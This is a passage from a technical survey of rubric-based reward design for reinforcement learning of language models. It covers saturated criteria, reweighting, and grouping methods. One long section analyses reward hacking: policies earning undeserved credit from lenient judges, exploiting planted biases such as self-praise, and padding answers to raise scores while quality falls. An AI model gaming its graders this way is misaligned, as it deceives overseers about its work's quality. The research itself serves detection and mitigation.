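Evidence from training also directly suggests that shortening a rubric loses information. The RRT researchers split each rubric into random halves and ranked the same rollouts with each half. The average correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was only 0.12 to 0.27 across datasets for the weighted sum and 0.25 to 0.28 for RRT. Some of this disagreement comes from groups in which one half gave every rollout the same score, which the researchers counted as a correlation of zero.

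This is compatible with the CDRRM result because the two tests compare different kinds of responses. The answers in a preference pair often differ in an obvious way that several criteria can detect, so removing a few makes little difference. Rollouts from a single policy tend to be much more alike, and their differences may show up on only one or two criteria. A rubric for training therefore probably needs more criteria than one for choosing between two finished answers, provided the criteria check different things.

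## When fixed criteria stop telling responses apart

A criterion gives no training signal if every rollout in a group gets the same mark on it, even if the criterion is sound. Such a criterion is saturated if every rollout meets it and unreachable if none does. *RuACT* measured how common both kinds were while Qwen3-4B trained on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions.

### Counting the criteria without a signal

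The researchers trained for 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight rollouts per question. This produced 12,800 groups of rollouts with an average of 9.6 criteria each, for a total of 122,768 observations of one criterion in one group. A criterion that describes a fault counts as met when the response avoids that fault.

| State of the criterion | Rollouts that meet it | Share of observations | Average per group |
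|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 8 of 8 | 35.69% | 3.4 |
| Unreachable | 0 of 8 | 25.19% | 2.4 |
| Informative | 1 to 7 of 8 | 39.12% | 3.8 |

So 60.88% of the observations gave no signal, and three quarters of the groups contained both saturated and unreachable criteria.

These shares barely changed during training. The combined share stayed between 58.95% and 60.86% at the checkpoints shown in the paper. The proportion of groups with a saturated criterion rose from 88.75% to 91.48%, while the proportion with an unreachable one stayed near 84%. Most of these criteria were too easy or too hard for the policy from the beginning, rather than becoming uninformative during training. But the policy's score on held-out medical questions rose by only about 3 points, and training covered less than one pass through the data. A longer run that returned to the same questions could saturate more criteria.

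Human-written rubrics have this problem too. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested two untrained policies on 1,300 prompts with human-written criteria and found that 17–26% of the criteria were saturated and 20–33% were unreachable. About half of the criteria with the highest weights gave no signal.

The labels depend on which responses are sampled. If a policy meets a criterion one time in ten, all eight rollouts will miss it 43% of the time. But most of the unreachable criteria in *RuACT* were met less often than that. Another 64 responses per question produced a success for only 21% of these criteria.

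### What is left when criteria cancel

Let $c$ be the part of the reward that comes from saturated and unreachable criteria, which is the same for every rollout, and let $d_i$ be the rest. Then

$$A_i = \frac{(c+d_i)-(c+\bar d)}{\text{std}(c+d)} = \frac{d_i-\bar d}{\text{std}(d)}$$

The constant cancels in the numerator's subtraction and does not change the standard deviation. The table shows what remains in three groups of four rollouts.

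| What separates the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One criterion with 5% of the weight | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| One criterion with all the weight | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

In the second group, the mean is 0.9625 and the standard deviation is 0.0217. The best rollout is 0.0375 above the mean, or 1.73 standard deviations. When only one criterion separates the rollouts in a group, its weight no longer matters, so a trivial criterion can affect the update as strongly as an essential one.

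The same is true of a judge's mistakes. Ten criteria and eight rollouts require 80 marks, so a judge that is right 98% of the time makes 1.6 errors per group on average. Those errors are a small part of the total difference between rollouts that differ on many criteria, but may account for all of it when the rollouts should get the same marks on almost every criterion. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation limit the damage, because the advantages in the second group would then be one twentieth of those in the third.

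### Teaching what is missing and splitting what is met

When a criterion is unreachable, the policy has no successful rollout to learn from. *RuACT* took 100 such criteria and stated each one in the prompt. The untrained policy then met them 91.25% of the time, compared with 1.13% without the hint. The paper concludes that the policy was capable of the behaviour. But some criteria contain the answer, so a model that reads them only has to repeat it. For example, one question asks how a disease is inherited, and its first criterion requires the response to say that the pattern is X-linked recessive.

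To teach the current policy, the method adds at most three unreachable criteria to the prompt as hints, and the policy writes one guided response. If this response earns a higher reward than all eight ordinary rollouts, the method goes back to the best ordinary rollout. At each word, it shifts the policy's predictions without the hints towards its predictions with them. Only 44.86% of guided responses passed the reward test, since a response can gain points on the hinted criteria and lose points on others.

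When a criterion is saturated, the policy's rollouts meet it, but it no longer separates the better ones from the rest. A second model proposes five narrower criteria, and the method keeps up to three that some rollouts meet and others miss. The original criterion keeps half of its weight, and the new ones share the other half. If the criterion for naming limewater were saturated, its 5 points could become 2.5 for naming it and 1.25 for each of two narrower criteria. Unlike in RRD, the original criterion stays in the rubric, and adding narrower ones doesn't increase the topic's total weight.

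The researchers used new rollouts and an independent judge model to check whether the restored differences reflected quality. Agreement in the table is the share of pairs that the reward and the judge ranked in the same order, with tied rewards counting as half.

| Criteria used for the reward | Pairs with different rewards | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 65.92% | 57.74% |
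| With narrower criteria | 88.85% | 60.77% |
| With mismatched narrower criteria | 90.44% | 53.62% |

Mismatched criteria separated the most pairs of responses but ranked them least accurately, so restoring differences between their scores can make a reward worse. Even the matched criteria raised agreement by only 3 points.

Averaged over four medical and science benchmarks, ordinary GRPO scored 56.52%, teaching alone 57.59%, splitting alone 57.34%, and the full method, which combines teaching and splitting, 59.12%. A simplified reweighting method scored 57.28%. About 60% of the full method's lead over reweighting came from one benchmark, ResearchQA, and each policy came from a single training run. On the two medical benchmarks, a simpler change to GRPO, which discards groups in which all rewards are equal, scored within half a point of the full method.

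Unreachable criteria can also become reachable under ordinary GRPO. The researchers followed 931 of them on training questions. By the end of ordinary GRPO, 35.02% had become reachable, meaning at least one of eight rollouts met each one, compared with 42.86% for the full method. On test questions, the full method reduced the share of unreachable criteria by only 1.93 percentage points more than GRPO did.

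### Testing a revised rubric from the same starting point

Two complete training runs with different rubrics soon diverge, and their final scores don't show which revision made the difference. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, ran a more controlled test on a 4-billion-parameter model that writes video scripts. They began with one shared rubric of six criteria for each of three video types. At the first revision, they copied the policy and trained both copies for 20 more steps, one with the old rubric and the other with the revised one. Both copies started with the same optimizer state and random state, and saw the prompts in the same order.

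GPT-5.4 scored scripts from both copies on twelve fixed measures, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The copy with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20, averaged over the three video types. Because the copies started out identical, the comparison separates the effect of changing the rubric at that point from the effects of earlier training.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of removing saturated criteria. The revision made easy criteria stricter, but it also rewrote very difficult ones as simpler steps, and either change could explain the gain. The test covers only one early revision per video type and one kind of writing. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the writer of the revised rubrics, so the revision may have moved them closer to what it scores highly. The copies can also diverge by chance once their rewards differ, so a gap of 0.79 points is weak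 evidence without repeated runs.

The main RARE method revises a separate rubric for each prompt and leaves unreachable criteria unchanged. When all eight scripts get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 compares the scripts and writes a replacement, changing at most three criteria at a time. In one example, all eight scripts included the required elements of a ghost story, so the replacement gave marks for an ending that explained the earlier events. One script still got full marks, but another got none because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure and left the supernatural events unexplained.

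Replacement criteria that described flaws worked better than those that described good qualities. Over complete runs, they raised the average score from 71.98 with fixed rubrics to 75.80, compared with 73.96 for criteria about good qualities. The Pitfall items in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, didn't help, probably because the RARE generator describes flaws in scripts the policy has just written, whereas the Pitfall items were written beforehand. Human raters also preferred the scripts from flaw-based training, choosing them in 38 of 60 pairs and the alternative in 13, so the gain isn't limited to GPT-5.4's scores.

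Once a criterion is replaced, the policy can lose the quality it measured. Tian and colleagues tested new scripts on the criteria they had removed. After the first pass through the data, 86.6% of scripts still got full marks on them, and by the end of training 90.4% did. The policy mostly kept the old qualities, but about one script in ten lacked something that all eight scripts had once included.

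### Why errors among the best responses matter most

Saturated criteria matter particularly because they leave good responses tied. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that how well training works depends largely on how accurate the reward is on those responses. They start from a standard result about training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal trained model, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where $r$ is the measured reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

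With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the probability of a response with a reward of 1 by about 22,000, and that of a response with a reward of 0.5 by only 148, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The trained model therefore almost always writes responses that the reward ranks near the top. Errors in ranking the lower responses hardly matter, because the model stops producing those responses.

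Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the starting model, and so are the measured rewards. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of responses with a measured reward of $u$. Training gives these responses a weight $w(u)$ that grows exponentially with $u$, so the average quality afterwards is

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The table applies this formula to a correct reward and to two rewards that reverse the order of half the responses. The starting average is 0.5, and with a smaller $\beta$, training optimizes the reward more strongly.

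| $\beta$ | Correct reward | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.769 | 0.750 | 0.631 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.595 |
| 0.02 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.520 |

Reversing the worst half costs almost nothing. Reversing the best half destroys most of the gain, and the loss grows as training pushes harder.

A saturated rubric is a milder problem than a reversed one because ties among the best responses halt progress rather than undo it. The theorem assumes that measured rewards are spread evenly, which rules out large groups of ties. But if a reward ranked the worst half of responses correctly and gave the best half the same top score, the same rule would make all of the best half equally more likely, and average quality would rise no further than 0.75. GRPO can turn saturation into reversal when it amplifies a judge's errors among tied responses.

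To separate top responses, Zhang and colleagues score a pool of responses with the current rubric, take the two highest, and ask GPT-4.1 to write or sharpen criteria that distinguish them. Then they score the pool again and repeat. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base using the resulting rubrics. The table shows the medical results, except for accuracy, which was measured on general prompts. A response wins if GPT-4.1 preferred it to one from the stronger Qwen3-8B, and accuracy is how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two responses was better.

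| Responses used to refine the rubric | Wins | HealthBench | Accuracy, strong responses | Accuracy, weak responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

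The comparison between single pairs fits the theory well. The pair from the stronger model raised accuracy on strong responses by 5.5 points and led to a better policy, while the pair from the weaker model raised it by only 1.9 points and barely changed the result. The last row fits less well because it has the best policy but not the highest accuracy on strong responses. Accuracy there is below 50% because a tie counts as an error, which suggests that many strong responses still got equal scores.

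The theory describes where training should end up, but GRPO needs differences among the policy's current responses. A small policy may be unable to meet a criterion that distinguishes between two excellent answers written by a stronger model. A rubric therefore needs some criteria near the policy's current level and some above it.

### Keeping the criteria and changing their weights

POW3R, a method from Tyagi and colleagues at Scale AI, keeps the criteria unchanged but gives more weight to those that currently distinguish between rollouts. People have already assigned each criterion a weight and a category, such as truthfulness or completeness, and every category keeps an equal share of the reward.

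For a category with four equally weighted criteria and 16 rollouts, POW3R calculates the standard deviation of each criterion's marks, divides it by the category's average, and averages the result with 1. It limits the resulting factor to between 0.67 and 1.5.

| Rollouts that meet the criterion | Old share of the category | Factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 25% | 0.67 | 15.8% |
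| 0 of 16 | 25% | 0.67 | 15.8% |
| 8 of 16 | 25% | 1.50 | 35.3% |
| 4 of 16 | 25% | 1.41 | 33.2% |

The weights move only a fifth of the way towards these values after each pass through the data. Saturated criteria keep some weight, so if the policy starts to fail one, that criterion immediately affects the advantages again.

If this category were the whole rubric, the new weights would barely change the advantages. The first two criteria still cancel, so the advantages would depend only on the last two, whose weights go from equal to a ratio of 1.06. Reweighting has more effect across categories, because the informative criteria now hold 68.5% of their category's weight instead of 50%, and so count for more against other categories. Tyagi and colleagues report that POW3R widened the spread of rewards within groups by 25–37%, but GRPO divides by that spread, so a wider spread doesn't by itself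 strengthen the signal.

The POW3R experiments covered six policies, three trained on image tasks and three on HealthBench. POW3R beat the ordinary weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points on the main rubric scores. Giving each category an equal share, without using the rollouts, produced nearly half of that gain on average.

POW3R also appeared to learn faster. On the image tasks, one policy reached a score of 46.0 by step 83, compared with step 249 for the weighted sum and step 332 for equal categories. The published settings make this hard to explain. The factors start at 1 and change only after a pass through the 8,000 training prompts. With at most 32 prompts per step, 83 steps would cover about a third of a pass, so POW3R's rewards should still have been identical to those with equal categories. Either the weights changed more often than the paper describes, or the early lead had another cause,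 such as chance.

Favouring criteria that divide the rollouts also favours criteria that the judge marks inconsistently. If a criterion is so vague that the judge marks it at random, the judge will mark about half the rollouts as meeting it, and POW3R will treat it as highly informative. The limits on the factors reduce this problem but don't remove it.

Other researchers have found smaller gains. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, POW3R beat the weighted sum by 0.9 points on average. The reweighting method in *RuACT*, which recalculates the weights for every group and doesn't balance categories, beat the weighted sum by 0.76 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.23 with Qwen3-1.7B.

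## When a model raises its rubric score and gives worse answers

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while moving away from the quality it was meant to measure. With rubrics, this can happen when the judge credits criteria that a response doesn't meet, or when the judge marks every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something important.

Mahmoud and colleagues separated these two failures by grading the same responses in two ways. To find judge errors, they compared the training judge's grades with those of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) using the same rubric. To find gaps in the rubric, they had the panel grade without it. They trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on medical and science questions, using model-written rubrics from the public dataset RubricHub. In each field they trained it once with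 GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more expensive gpt-oss-120b.

### Credit for criteria that a response does not meet

Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical marks and 75.8% of science marks, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both fields. Most of GPT-4o-mini's mistakes gave undeserved credit. In science, 19.8% of its marks did so, while 4.4% wrongly withheld credit.

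Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 steps apart to see whether the policies learned to exploit such mistakes. Among the criteria that the judge credited only at the later checkpoint, they calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise with GPT-4o-mini.

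Part of the rise may come from how the measure works. When a policy stops improving, it meets few new criteria, so a larger share of its new credits comes from the judge's random errors. But HealthBench scores suggest that answer quality also fell. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, went from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%. The policy trained with the weaker judge still finished well above its starting score, so in this case exploitation reversed only part of the gain.

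The undeserved credits fall into three groups. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions.

Checking every criterion with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample responses, and calculate how likely the policy is to write the same responses without the rubric. In all four runs, that likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it.

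### Planting a bias and deleting the evidence

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to know which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which the bias is known. One judge grades the response normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the response contains a chosen feature:

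$$R_{\text{biased}} = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The feature is a set of specific words, a blessing, praise for the response itself, or a particular format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. They defined the start of hacking as the first step at which the gap between the two rewards had widened and the feature was common among high-scoring responses.

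Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, at very different times. On VerInstruct, it began at step 116 for specific words, step 301 for format and step 478 for self-praise. It began sooner for features that were more closely associated with good responses early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful responses have higher odds of containing the feature than unsuccessful ones. The ratios were 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53, respectively. On HealthBench, hacking began at steps 68, 91 and 460 for features with ratios of 1.02, 0.91 and 0.57. Six runs are few, but the pattern makes sense because training that rewards good responses also reinforces the features that tend to appear in them.

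The policy did not learn to hack the judge with blessings on VerInstruct or with format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced those features. A judge can therefore have a serious flaw that does no harm until the policy happens to produce the feature that triggers it.

The damage also depended on which bias was added. Training without a bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1, while the bonuses for specific words and blessings still allowed slight gains, to 44.4 and 43.2. CHERRL shows that adding a bias is enough to cause hacking, but its fixed bonus of 0.5 is usually a larger and more predictable error than undeserved credit for a single criterion.

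*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the judge's own errors instead of planted ones. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit.

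To measure this, they took 1,000 rollouts that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 edit each in two ways. One edit removed everything that met the criterion and kept the general statements. The other removed the general statements and kept the required content. The table shows how often the judge still gave credit after each edit.

| Judge | Required content removed | General statements removed |
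|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

For GPT-4o-mini, removing the required content reduced credit by only 11 points more than removing irrelevant text did. The test depends on GPT-5.5 having deleted everything relevant, and some of the original credits may already have been undeserved. Even so, credit that is still given this often after the required content is removed can't depend much on that content.

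The MetaRubric method asks the judge for three scores per criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion. Since the same judge gives all three scores, one mistake can affect all of them. Fan and Yoon therefore add a reward from a small separate model, which answers multiple-choice questions about the required facts using only the response. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the full method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 points, and on HealthBench-Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The full method also rewrites criteria, changes weights and trains on altered versions of the prompts, so these gains don't show how much the stricter scoring contributed.

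### When the marks are right and the answer is worse

A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to 500 prompts from the starting model and the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

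| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the pattern. About 90.2% of their weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, responses met more of the criteria for including something (up from 27.6% to 42.5%) but slightly fewer of the criteria for avoiding something (down from 51.6% to 49.6%). Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

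Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that it is easy to list what an answer should include but hard to list every way it can become bloated or misleading. They call their evidence correlational because they didn't train a policy on rubrics with more penalties.

### Whether judges without a rubric are a fair standard

The panel without a rubric still had detailed instructions to rate conciseness and relevance separately, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. These are reasonable preferences, but they are close to the opposite of what the training rubrics reward. The factual scale is also based on the number of errors rather than the error rate, with a score of 5 for one or two wrong claims and 3 for three or four. A response twice as long with the same error rate would therefore score lower. This matters here because responses that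 met more of the content criteria contained more wrong claims, but not a higher proportion of wrong claims.

The result is also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the panel without a rubric preferred the starting model in 57% of cases with a clear winner under both ways of judging. The average overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the same policy's score under the physicians' criteria rose from 21.2% to 30.8%. No physicians directly compared the two sets of answers.

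*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge. It trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary weighted sums in four fields, then asked two other models to compare its answers with the untrained model's, without a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained model's answers, excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the responses.

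| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges gave opposite verdicts under the same instructions. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer and less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the completeness as worth the extra length.

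A judge without a rubric can therefore help detect that something has gone wrong, but it can't establish which answer is better. In medicine, criteria written by physicians also provide evidence. HealthBench has a set of general criteria that several physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls the score on these criteria "appropriateness" and the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria "coverage". Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

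Another model still graded the answers. Under Doubao-lite, a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. The evidence in medicine supports the direction of the change well, but not its size.

### Changing only how the marks are combined

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "My baby has a fever." The policy trained with a weighted sum replies with almost 11,000 characters and fails both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. A weighted sum allows this because points for extra advice can make up for a missing decision.

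The researchers first measured this incentive by editing 300 of the untrained model's medical answers and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about the same as the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

Their remedy, ProRubric, divides a rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. For a patient with urgent symptoms, these might be ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its points only if the response meets all of its criteria. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ or avoids the fault it describes, and let $W_k$ be the sum of the absolute weights in group $k$. The reward is

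$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

In the limewater example, suppose the first group, with a weight of 8, requires naming limewater and saying that it turns milky. The second, with a weight of 6, requires explaining the calcium carbonate and avoiding the splint error. Response C, which omits limewater, and Response D, which mentions only limewater, both scored 0.5 under the weighted sum. With the groups, C scores 0.43 and D scores 0. But Responses A and B tie at 0.57, although only B makes the false claim. A also fails the second group because it leaves out the calcium carbonate.

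The formula changes which improvements raise the score. Under a weighted sum, meeting a 1-point criterion always adds 1 point. In a group of three such criteria, meeting one more adds 3 points, but only if the response already meets the other two. If the model can't meet one of the criteria, it can't earn any of the group's points.

ProRubric rewrites each group as a short description and adds a clause that voids the whole group if the answer makes a specified failure, such as delaying urgent care. To separate the effects of rewriting and grouping, the researchers also trained policies on the original wording. The table shows medical results for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three training runs.

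| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in joint groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Shortening responses and changing the weights recovered almost nothing. This is strong evidence that summing the criterion scores causes part of the loss.

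It is weaker evidence for ProRubric in particular. Giving one overall rating for the whole rubric (implicit aggregation) worked equally well in medicine. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within groups scored 36.3, so a strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, where it recovered 7.5 points, compared with at most 3.2 for the methods that kept the original wording.

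All of these policies remained far below the starting model on appropriateness, partly because points still add up across groups. ProRubric's responses averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the starting model and 11,700 for the weighted sum. A simpler approach, training a policy to imitate responses chosen for their high rubric scores, matched ProRubric's HealthBench score and did better on appropriateness, at 66.3, though it lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions in medicine and science. So the harm came from training a policy to push the score higher, not from high-scoring responses themselves.

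### Hiding some of the criteria at each step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, keep the same criteria and still sum their scores, but ignore a random share of the criteria at every training step to stop the policy from relying on any one of them. All rollouts for a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable.

Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, and two responses each lead their group by 5 points. One response's lead comes from a single criterion worth 5 points, and the other's comes from five criteria worth 1 point each. Both leads average 2.5 points over many steps, but at any given step the first lead is either 0 or 5 points, while the second is between 1 and 4 points 94% of the time. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gives a noisier signal than a broad improvement.

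Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policies on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions with rubrics. The table shows Sonnet's scores, with the last three columns averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | Best score, none hidden | Late, none hidden | Late, 30% hidden | Late, 50% hidden |
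|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout reduced the late decline in almost every case, without extra judging. But the best score without dropout (around step 200 for the 8B policies) was higher than any late score with it. A developer who can regularly check the policy with a stronger judge would gain more by stopping early. Dropout is more useful when nobody knows when the score peaks. Each result comes from one training run. Part of the decline in science may come from truncated answers, because late in training every response from the 8B policy without dropout reached the length limit.

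In medicine, hiding 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than hiding none. The reweighting method POW3R had the lowest late score, 27.0. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that it concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a rubric states a requirement twice, hiding each criterion independently with probability one half removes both copies only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria together and improved Sonnet's scores further at every model size. Neither version is likely to reduce padding much, because a long response gains points on many criteria at once and so looks like a broad improvement.

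### Which failures a revised rubric can fix

Some judge errors come from how a criterion is worded. With the wording "considers the patient's location", a judge can give credit for a vague remark, so Fan and Yoon would change it to "asks for the patient's location". Splitting criteria that require two things could also help, because 32.9% of the undeserved credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' study came from judges accepting answers with only one of two required elements.

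Joint groups could bring that problem back. In ProRubric, the judge gives a single verdict on a description that may combine ten criteria, so it has many chances to overlook a missing part. A developer could avoid this by having the judge mark each criterion separately, then applying the joint rule in code.

The judge must be able to apply a rubric, however clearly it is worded. With the same rubrics, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the judge cut the share of new credits in medicine that were undeserved from as much as 65% to about 20%. The remaining errors, and the vacuous credit that the newer GPT-5.4-mini often gave, suggest that a better judge will reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

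A revised rubric should be able to fix omissions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this directly by adding one criterion to every rubric, which requires the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With an ordinary weighted sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did. This result suggests that the medical criteria and the weighted sum both contributed to the collapse, although the paper says the criteria did not. Part of the gain is to be expected, since the new criterion covers nearly the same things that the physicians' criteria check. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, still 11 points below the starting model.

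A developer can often find out which repair is needed by having a stronger judge use the same rubric to regrade high-scoring rollouts from late in training. If the new marks are much lower, the training judge or the rubric's wording is at fault. If the marks hold up but the answers are worse, a reviewer can look for the defect and check whether any criterion covers it. If one does, points from other criteria are making up for the defect, and the developer needs to change how the marks are combined. RubricArmor uses attacks before training to search for defects that no criterion covers.

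## Adding criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses

Anyone who looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training has to guess what the policy will do. OnlineRubrics, which Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI introduced in October 2025, instead adds criteria during training as new faults and strengths appear in the policy's responses. It starts from a human-written rubric. At every training step, a model compares pairs of responses and derives new criteria to add.

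### One training step

For each prompt, OnlineRubrics samples eight responses from the current policy and eight from a control policy. The control is either the model before training or the policy from one step earlier. It then pairs the responses, and o3-mini compares the two in each pair.

o3-mini also receives the existing rubric. Its instructions are to find differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turn them into criteria with positive whole-number weights. Each new criterion must describe something in one of the two responses, which stops the model from adding requirements out of its general knowledge. The instructions also ask for signs of reward hacking, including switches of language that might confuse the judge. If a pair suggests nothing worth adding, o3-mini returns an empty list.

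Eight comparisons tend to produce overlapping proposals. In another call, a model merges criteria that require the same thing and combines their weights, so a requirement that came up in several pairs can count for more. This leaves about eight new criteria. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the rollouts on both the human criteria and the new ones, and GRPO updates the policy using the ordinary weighted sum. In the published algorithm, the list of additions starts empty each time a prompt comes up, so criteria don't accumulate over training.

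The comparisons moderately increase the number of LLM calls. With 16 rollouts and one grading call for each, a fixed rubric takes 16 calls per prompt, while OnlineRubrics takes 25 (eight more for the comparisons and one for merging). *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains its evaluator alongside the policy and uses OnlineRubrics as a baseline, reports a smaller difference, with 40 calls per step for OnlineRubrics and 32 for a fixed rubric, but it assumes only one comparison per prompt.

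### What the limewater rubric misses

Rezaei and colleagues' own version of the limewater example has a single criterion, worth 9 points, for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two responses say to bubble the gas through limewater and explain that calcium carbonate makes it milky. One adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds that calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acidic conditions. Both get full marks, but Rezaei and colleagues consider the first addition a strength that the rubric overlooks and the second accurate but unnecessary.

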